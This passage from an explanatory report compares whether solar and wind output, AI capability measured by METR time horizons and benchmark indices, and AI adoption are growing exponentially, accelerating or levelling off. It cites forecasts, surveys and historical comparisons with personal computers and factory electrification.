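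| Year | Countries past takeoff | World share | Gain over previous five years (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.6% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 8 | 5.3% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 9 | 9.6% | 4.3 |
| 25 | 10 | 13.9% | 4.3 |
| 30 | 10 | 17.5% | 3.6 |
| 35 | 10 | 19.2% | 1.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 19.9% | 0.7 |

The world share follows an S-curve, although no country's share does. Global growth accelerates as more countries take off, and it slows as the early ones stop growing. In year 15, a forecaster with only the world total would see that solar's share had grown 2.65-fold in five years. Extending that exponential gives 14% in year 20, well above the actual 9.6%. A forecaster with the national figures would know that eight of the ten countries had already taken off. Even if all ten grew at full speed, the world share could gain only five percentage points in five years, reaching 10.3%.

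Something similar may be happening with solar. Jakhmola and colleagues count 90 countries where it had taken off by 2023. They estimate that solar takes 15 years to spread from 10% to 90% of the countries where it will eventually take off, compared with 23 years for wind. Such a rapid spread would make global growth look more explosive than growth in a typical country, but this source of acceleration would also run out sooner.

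Real countries also differ greatly in size. China accounted for more than 60% of the growth in renewable capacity in 2025, so a change in Chinese policy is visible in the world total. Smaller countries' pulses are more likely to cancel out.

### Why the forecasts disagree

Wagenvoort's team forecasts total energy, while Jakhmola's forecasts shares of electricity, which can't exceed 100%. If world electricity generation doubles to about 65 PWh by 2050, the PROLONG forecasts convert as follows.

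| Forecast for 2050 | Solar, 90% interval | Wind, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wagenvoort's team | 18–290 PWh (median 85) | 4–17 PWh |
| PROLONG | 6–30 PWh (median 14) | 10–31 PWh (median 17) |

PROLONG's figures are lower than those from Wagenvoort's team for solar but higher for wind, even though its wind figures cover only onshore turbines. Solar's world total is still growing almost exponentially, so a curve fitted to it rises steeply. PROLONG's solar figures are lower because it gives more weight to countries where solar's first acceleration has already ended. Growth in wind's world total is slowing, so an S-curve fitted to it levels off toward a ceiling, while PROLONG allows for another pulse.

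Converting shares into totals explains only part of the gap. The median solar share in PROLONG is about 21% in 2050. For that share to equal 85 PWh, the world would have to generate about 400 PWh of electricity, more than 12 times as much as in 2025. The disagreement is mainly about whether rapid growth continues.

Policy is the other main difference. Wagenvoort's forecasts don't depend on any particular policy, but they allow for helpful policies pushing growth towards the top of the range and harmful ones pushing it towards the bottom. In Jakhmola's account, policy often starts and ends the pulses. *Policy-driven growth of technologies to accelerate climate action* (Jewell, Cherp and colleagues, 2026) also emphasises backlash and policy reversals, which make growth hard to anticipate. The Oxford researchers accept that policy matters too. *Climate policy reforms and the acceleration of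 solar and wind diffusion*, which Farmer wrote with Tankwa and Ravigné (2026), finds that early support brings much larger proportional gains than later support, and that solar responds to policy more than wind does.

### What to look for by 2030

Solar generated about 8.3% of the world's electricity in 2025, up roughly 1.5 percentage points in a year. The IEA expects solar output to rise by about 600 TWh again in 2026 and by a similar amount in 2027, while electricity demand grows by 3.6% and then 3.8%, according to Solarserver's *IEA* (2026). If demand keeps growing by 3.7% a year, different growth paths for solar would lead to the following results in 2030.

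| Solar growth from 2025 | Output in 2030 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 600 TWh more each year | 5.7 PWh | 15% |
| 20% a year | 6.7 PWh | 17% |
| 30% a year | 10.0 PWh | 26% |

PROLONG's median for 2030 is 12.3%, with a 90% interval of 8.5 to 18.1%. The median already looks low, since the share would reach it by growing at only about half its recent pace. A share above 18%, which would take growth of about 21% a year, would be strong evidence against the model and for near-exponential growth.

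A share of 15% or less would favour Jakhmola's view. If output keeps rising by 600 TWh a year, percentage growth will fall to about 12% by 2030. Reaching 85 PWh in 2050 would then require growth of more than 14% a year for two decades, so percentage growth would have to rise again. On an S-curve with a fixed ceiling, percentage growth only declines, apart from random shocks. A share that low would therefore be strong evidence against the median forecast from Wagenvoort's team, but much weaker evidence against the team's 90% interval, which is too wide for a few years of data to refute.

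The claim that global growth can't outpace growth in the leading countries could be disproved even sooner. If solar output grew by 30% a year, its share of world electricity would rise by about 3.3 percentage points in 2028, more than its share in China rose in the record year of 2024. National figures would also show whether growth in large countries keeps accelerating well past 3% of electricity or settles at a steady pace.

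According to needsofthemany98, in *Stop Calling It Exponential Growth*, BloombergNEF and SolarPower Europe both expect solar installations to recover from their 2026 decline and set new records by 2027 or 2028. A recovery could be another pulse or a return to rapid growth, so the average over several years is more informative than one good or bad year.

Wind offers a separate test. PROLONG's median forecast is that onshore wind will supply 13.4% of electricity in 2030, or about 5.2 PWh. The IEA expects solar to overtake wind in 2026, which implies that wind will generate less than about 3.3 PWh that year. Wind would need to grow by at least 12% a year to reach PROLONG's median. Growth of 8% a year or less would support the view that wind is approaching a ceiling. It would leave wind at about 11.5% of electricity or lower in 2030, an outcome to which PROLONG gives a 5% chance.

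## Whether growth in AI capability is exponential, accelerating or levelling off

Wind and solar output can be measured in terawatt-hours, but AI capability has no such unit, and the choice of measure affects whether progress looks exponential, accelerating or nearly over. Most measures are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers give to each new model. A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so it has to flatten even if the models keep improving. Suppose the top score is 50%, and the best model's odds of answering correctly (right answers divided by wrong ones) double every six months. The top score reaches 94% after two years and gains less than six points in the next two.

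When a benchmark becomes too easy, researchers usually write a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the two tests aren't comparable, so nobody can draw a long trend line through both.

### A measure without a cap

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), proposed measuring AI models in human working time instead. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR pays specialists to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits this curve:

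p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

Success rates still can't exceed 100%. There is no upper limit on h, but researchers need long enough tasks to measure it. METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. It also explains that a time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an AI system works, since models usually finish much faster than people. The chance of success varies between tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% for each. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had a horizon of about two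 and a quarter hours. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A doubling time of D months converts to yearly growth as follows:

growth per year = 2^(12/D)

The original study found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, or 3.3-fold growth a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 10-fold growth a year. Over three years, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by 35 and the faster one by about 1,000. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

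The estimated doubling time also depends on the years and tasks included. METR recalculated it after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks.

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first figure in the last column uses the older estimates for models released before 2023.) Doubling times are shorter in the later periods on both task sets, as they would be if growth were superexponential. But changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The new tasks lowered the estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5, which made the line between them steeper.

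The November estimate of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is no faster than the figures for 2024 onwards. The time horizons therefore fit a single speed-up around 2024 at least as well as growth that keeps getting faster, although the tasks have changed again since then.

### The case for levelling off

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data fit an S-curve as well as they fit an exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fitted curve had already passed its inflection point, on 6 June 2025.

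METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for a model released in April 2025 and 109 minutes for one released in July. A logistic curve with its midpoint near those values has a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

The result depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured error. They chose the curve with the smallest squared error in the horizon itself, while METR fits its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. The table shows how much a 10% error adds to the total squared error under Ge and colleagues' method.

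| Model | Time horizon | Squared error if the curve is 10% off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 0.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 31 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 173 minutes | 299 |

The same percentage error counts about 1,000 times as much for the newest model as for GPT-4. Giving GPT-4 twice its real horizon adds no more to a curve's penalty than missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by 3%. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, whose horizons rose in a nearly straight line. Measuring the horizon in hours instead of minutes would not help, because it would change all the errors by the same factor.

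A logarithmic scale suits these data better because it weights a 10% error equally for every model, and METR's estimates for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction.

Ge and colleagues also report an average squared error of 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. They fitted the S-curve to minimise squared error, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise a different quantity, and they tested both curves on the same data used to fit them.

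### Two curves multiplied together

The paper's second model is more interesting, because it proposes a reason for the slowdown. It treats the time horizon as the product of two abilities:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r)

Here b is the ability of the underlying language model, and r is the extra ability it gains from being trained to reason through a problem in writing before it answers. For models without this training, r is zero. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first prominent model trained this way. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants.

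Multiplying two growing quantities also multiplies their growth factors. If each ability grows 1.8-fold a year, the horizon grows 3.2-fold. Once the first ability levels off, the horizon's growth falls to 1.8-fold a year, and once the second does, it stops. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for any number of evenly spaced logistic curves. Growth is exponential before the first inflection point, then slows in stages, and ends after the last inflection point unless a new technology arrives, as transistors did after vacuum tubes in computing.

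Fitted to METR's data, the model puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the data could not favour either forecast until several months after the paper came out. Ge and colleagues say they aimed "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and that continued exponential growth is also plausible. They did not offer a rigorous forecast.

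### What later models showed

Later measurements count against the single S-curve. METR had already estimated a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that Ge and colleagues left out. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Tasks | Time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
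| Claude Opus 4.5 | 170 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 228 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 228 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The results for Opus 4.5 alone don't rule out a ceiling of just over three hours, because both of its intervals include that figure. The interval for Opus 4.6 lies entirely above it. The change of tasks explains little of the gap. Among the recent models METR measured on both sets of tasks, the largest increase was 55%, for GPT-5. Raising the ceiling by 55% brings it only to about five hours, and the figure of 27 hours by November 2026 is more than five times as high.

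The product model's forecast was also poor, though its general argument may still be right. An exponential that doubles every seven months from one hour in March 2025 reaches about seven hours in November 2026, and the product model predicted that growth would be falling behind that curve by then. Actual growth was faster than both. Growth may still need new breakthroughs to continue, but either the dates that Ge and colleagues estimated for the slowdown were too early or another source of growth took over in time.

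Fitting an S-curve to early data often gives a ceiling that is too low. METR doesn't use a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown and the fitted ceiling would be too unstable.

### Eight curves and four measures

If progress isn't levelling off, it could be steady or accelerating. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), a report by the research group Epoch AI, compares these possibilities using four measures of capability. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. Steady progress forms a straight line when the ECI, or the logarithm of METR's time horizon, is plotted against time.

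| Measure | Earliest forecast used data up to | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Yes |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML, a machine-learning coding benchmark | January 2025 | No |

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was one straight line. The second was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the third was a line with at most one bend. The other five curved upwards by different amounts. The steepest, a hyperbola, reached infinity on a particular date.

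Epoch AI compared the curves using a backtest. It fitted each curve to the early data, forecast the next six months, added another data point and repeated the process. It also checked how easily the ranking changed when it removed single observations, and prepared the data in four ways in case more frequent releases made progress look faster than it was.

Across the three measures that sped up, the pair of straight lines forecast best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The straight lines imply that progress sped up once and has been steady since, while the upward curves imply that it will keep getting faster.

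WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its data best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in the trend.

The three measures that accelerated cover mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, on a very large scale. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work without checkable answers.

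None of the eight curves levels off. The bent line and the pair of lines could still have revealed a slowdown, so the results are evidence that progress hadn't slowed by early 2026. But the test did not compare accelerating growth with an S-curve whose ceiling is still far away, and the two would look much the same on data like these.

More recent figures suggest that growth has sped up slightly further. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI used its own version of the ECI to track leading models and found gains of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024.

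### AI in AI research

AI progress may accelerate further because AI now helps to build AI. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much this had sped up the company's progress. They reviewed unreleased models' test scores and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

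The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

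METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of it. By that estimate, if progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI help. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new data, extra staff or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but wouldn't explain why it lasted.

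Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

The public evidence on how much AI helps researchers is mixed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. In an earlier survey, METR (2026) found that people typically thought AI tools made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

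In a separate note, Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the effect from Anthropic's output of code, which was eight times as high per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was as good as before, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A simple formula shows why eight times the code can mean far less than eight times the research:

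speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a/s)

Here a is the share of working time that AI speeds up, and s is the factor by which that work speeds up. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the researcher works 1.8 times as fast overall. This formula assumes researchers keep doing the same mix of work. If they switch to projects that need more code, the gain could be larger.

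### How feedback changes the curve

If better AI speeds up research, each improvement can bring the next one sooner, and growth can become superexponential. Suppose the time horizon takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. The first four doublings then take 12, 9.6, 7.7 and 6.1 months. The total never exceeds 60 months, however many doublings there are, so in this calculation the horizon becomes infinite after five years, though in reality something would slow the growth first.

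Research can also get harder as the easiest ideas run out. If each doubling takes w times as much work as the last, and better AI makes researchers s times as fast in the meantime, then:

next doubling time = current doubling time × w/s

If w is 1.5 and s is 1.8, the doubling time falls by 17%. If s is only 1.4, it rises by 7%, and growth slows even though AI is still speeding up research.

METR's estimate isn't enough to tell which of these is happening, because it compares the pace of progress in just two periods. If the growth rate doubled once and then stayed constant, growth would still be exponential. To show that growth was superexponential, METR would need evidence that the pace was still rising, and it has only about a year of data from the faster period.

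The formula for working time also shows one way the feedback could stall. If AI makes 80% of research ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole becomes 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, research would be only five times faster. The remaining 20% might be choosing what to study, or waiting for experiments to run on a limited number of chips.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. According to iXBT, OpenAI's staff said the main ideas behind its latest models still came mostly from people.

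METR saw no evidence that limits on ideas, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that assessment, which changed several times as Anthropic provided more information. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself, less than a year away. The extrapolation could be right, but it assumes that AI will take over the remaining parts of research as quickly as it took over the first ones.

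Another year of time-horizon measurements may not show whether growth is exponential or accelerating. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will rise from 27 hours to about 270 by November 2027. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it will reach about 390 hours. The uncertainty intervals around recent estimates are much wider than that difference.

### Judging a trend by its age

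Scott Alexander, who wrote *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, offers a way to estimate how long a trend will last without knowing what causes it. Suppose a forecaster comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A seven-year-old trend will last at least two more years if no more than 7/9 of its life has passed, and the chance of that is 7/9. It therefore has a 22% chance of ending within two years. For a trend of age t, the general formula is:

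chance of ending within y years = 1 − t/(t + y)

By this formula, the same trend has a 42% chance of ending within five years and a 50% chance of ending within seven. This is a useful answer to someone who thinks an exponential must be about to end just because all exponentials eventually do.

The estimated chance that the trend will end within two years depends on when the forecaster thinks it began. An age of seven years roughly matches METR's data, which start with GPT-2 in 2019. A forecaster who dates the trend from 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, gets a 13% chance. One who thinks reasoning models started a new trend in September 2024 gets 48%.

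A trend can also end because growth speeds up. The seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025 no longer fits recent models, so in one sense that trend has already ended. Alexander's formula gives the chance that a trend will change, but not whether growth will then be faster or slower.

The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment in its life is doubtful too. People usually notice a trend after it has become impressive, which may be late in its life. The formula also uses only a trend's age, so it can't show when a particular trend is about to end. For a trend that will last 20 years, it gives a 67% chance of ending within two years when the trend is one year old, but only a 10% chance when it is 18 years old and has two years left. A forecaster who knows that budgets are about to shrink, or that a new training method has just worked, should adjust the estimate.

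### Benchmark tasks and real work

All of this evidence comes from tests, and critics doubt that the tests represent real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are contrived and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. A computer scores every task, which rules out much of the work that requires judgment. The tasks also involve no cooperation or competition, and few have severe penalties for mistakes or limits on the resources a model can use.

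METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. The people it timed were skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but came to each task without background knowledge. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and says an employee who knew the project would probably be faster. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its expanded set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

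These problems affect the horizons more than their growth rate. If every human time were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain human times and failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more capable people. Doing so would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate growth.

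Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar for work that has to be reliable. In METR's formula, a model with β = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. If β stays the same, both horizons double at the same rate, and METR reports very similar trends for the two. METR hasn't measured horizons at 99% reliability, which would require many more very short tasks.

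Equal percentage gains may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so their later gains are, if anything, more impressive than the doubling times suggest.

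Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Without such units, nobody can establish that capability itself is growing exponentially or levelling off. Claims about a particular measure avoid this problem, and they can be useful if the measure predicts something people care about, such as how much work an employer can hand over to AI.

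For its November update, METR also tested models on work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks.

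The most direct challenge comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses internal records from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes far shorter tasks in practice than the charts imply, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed real research tasks without help.

| Human time required | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
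|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the two figures for each month gives a rough time horizon for OpenAI's own work of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. METR's longest horizon in November was about 12 times as long, so Naam is right about the level. But the figures still imply a doubling time of about five months, shorter than METR's original seven.

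The same calculation for 80% success gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which agrees with Naam's observation that reliable performance has improved much more slowly. This estimate is weak because it extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks that OpenAI measured. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have given the agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. If the tasks got harder, the success rates understate the agents' improvement.

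## How fast AI is being adopted

An AI system may be able to do a task long before many people use it for that. In the spring of 2026, about six in ten working-age Americans used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, but it assisted with only about 6% of working hours.

AI adoption follows four separate curves: the number of people who use AI at all, the number who use it regularly, the number of firms that use it, and the share of work done with it. In the table, the figures for people and hours come from the Real-Time Population Survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, as reported by Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and in The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* The business figures come from the Census Bureau, as reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

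| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 44.6% (Q3 2024) | 61.8% (Q2 2026) |
| Employed adults who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (Q3 2024) | 39.2% (Q2 2026) |
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (November 2026) |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (2024) | 6.3% (Q2 2026) |

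### People and hours

The first row counts anyone who answers yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" or to a similar question about use outside work, so someone who uses it once a month counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure, 49% in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Pew asked only about chatbots, and it included people over 64, who use them much less. Pew also found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, so at least 11% read AI's output without using a chatbot.

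The number of people who have tried AI is harder to track. Pew asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" until 2025, when 34% of adults said they had. The figure for 2026 is 44%, but the question changed, so Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) marks a break between the two. A count of people who have ever tried AI also can't fall when they stop using it, so it is a poor measure of continuing use.

Regular use is much less common. Pew found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily. Gallup's polling found that daily use at work rose from 13% of employees in February (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*) to 16% in August (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

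The share of work is the lowest of the four curves. Workers estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of their hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% in 2024, though these estimates are rough. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3% of tasks are done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. These surveys would also miss work that AI agents do on their own, so they may increasingly understate how much work AI does.

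### Firms and the wording of the question

Until late 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. In September 2025, about 10% said they had. The bureau then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", and in mid-November 17% said they had. According to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), the change raised reported use by 159% in manufacturing, where a firm might use AI for emails but not on the production line. A forecaster who joined the two series would have seen a sudden acceleration that came mostly from the change in wording.

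The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first survey with the new name, while "yes" answers fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. Nobody has established that the new name caused these changes. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose slightly, from 27% to 28%.

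Noise can also mislead. In September 2025, a widely shared chart from the investment firm Apollo appeared to show AI use among large companies falling from about 14% to 12%. Willison (2026) updated the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the broader question, use in companies with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in early 2026 to almost 41% in October.

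Estimates also depend on whether researchers count firms or workers. If 99 firms with ten employees each don't use AI and one firm with 1,000 employees does, 1% of firms use it but about half of all workers are at a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use at 18% of firms around the start of 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Allen reports that a Federal Reserve survey of executives gives an employment-weighted figure of 78%. This figure may be higher because executives know more about their firms' use of AI or feel some pressure to report it.

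Even where firms use AI, its effects may be small so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years.

### Personal computers and the internet

Comparing AI with earlier technologies requires a start date for each. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) use the first mass-market product launch: the IBM PC in 1981 for personal computers and ChatGPT in November 2022 for generative AI. For the internet, they use its opening to commercial traffic in 1995. The table also shows an earlier possible start date for each technology.

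| Technology | Share of Americans using it | Years since mass-market launch | Years since an earlier start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers, 1984 | about 20% | 3 | 7 (Apple II, 1977) |
| Internet, 1997 | about 20% | 2 | 4 (Mosaic browser, 1993) |
| Generative AI, 2024 | 45% | under 2 | 4 (GPT-3, 2020) |

AI is ahead in both columns. Its lead over the PC shrinks if the earlier start date is used for AI but not for the PC, because the comparison is then between 45% after four years for AI and 20% after three years for the PC.

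Generative AI has also spread faster at work than computers did. Census surveys found that about 25% of American workers used a computer on the job in 1984 and 37% in 1989. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. But only 12% had used it every day in the previous week, and workers who had computers in 1984 may well have spent much more time using them.

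The IBM PC cost $1,565 without a monitor or disk drive. Early internet users needed a computer, a modem and a phone line. ChatGPT was free and ran on computers and phones that most Americans already owned, over networks that companies had spent decades building. Much of AI's early lead therefore came from how little new users had to buy. That lead is weaker evidence of how fast AI will spread where it needs something new, such as better records or a different way of organising work.

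### Electric motors in factories

Factories took about four decades to get large productivity gains from electric power. Thomas Edison opened his Pearl Street generating station in New York in 1882, and manufacturers began using electric motors soon afterwards. Warren Devine describes the transition in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). Paul David, the economist who studied the reaper, uses this delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had raised productivity so little.

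| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | about a quarter |
| 1919 | just over half |
| 1929 | about four-fifths |

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use. Owners built upwards to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to the power they needed instead of the order of the work.

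At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but power was a small part of most manufacturers' costs. Group drive came next, in which each motor turned a short shaft for several machines. The largest gains came from unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor. Owners could then put machines in the order of production, stop one without stopping the rest, and use lighter single-storey buildings with room for overhead cranes.

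Owners often needed a new factory to get these benefits, and it rarely made sense to scrap a working one. Electricity also became cheaper relative to other goods during the 1910s. Annual productivity growth in manufacturing then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David found that the growth of electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of that increase. Industries that installed more motors may also have modernised in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the motors caused the faster growth.

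The share of working hours assisted by AI in 2026 was close to the share of factory power supplied by electric motors in 1899. The measures aren't equivalent, because a motor fully powered its machine, while an hour counts as assisted even if AI helped only a little. The odds of an hour being assisted are doubling about every 2.7 years, while the equivalent odds for electric power took nearly five years to double. At that pace, AI would assist with half of all working hours in about ten years, whereas motors took about twenty years to go from 5% to half of factory power. The evidence for this forecast is weak because it comes from less than two years of survey data.

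### Whether institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's economic effects will arrive over decades. They separate progress in AI methods from three later steps: developers build useful products, people adopt them, and organisations change how they work. The last step depends on how quickly people and institutions can change, so faster progress in AI methods doesn't speed it up by much. Where errors are dangerous, organisations also need to test the product in use. One of their examples is a widely used tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital.

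They also question the comparison with the PC. They think AI may well have spread more slowly, once they allow for hours of use and the cost of buying a computer.

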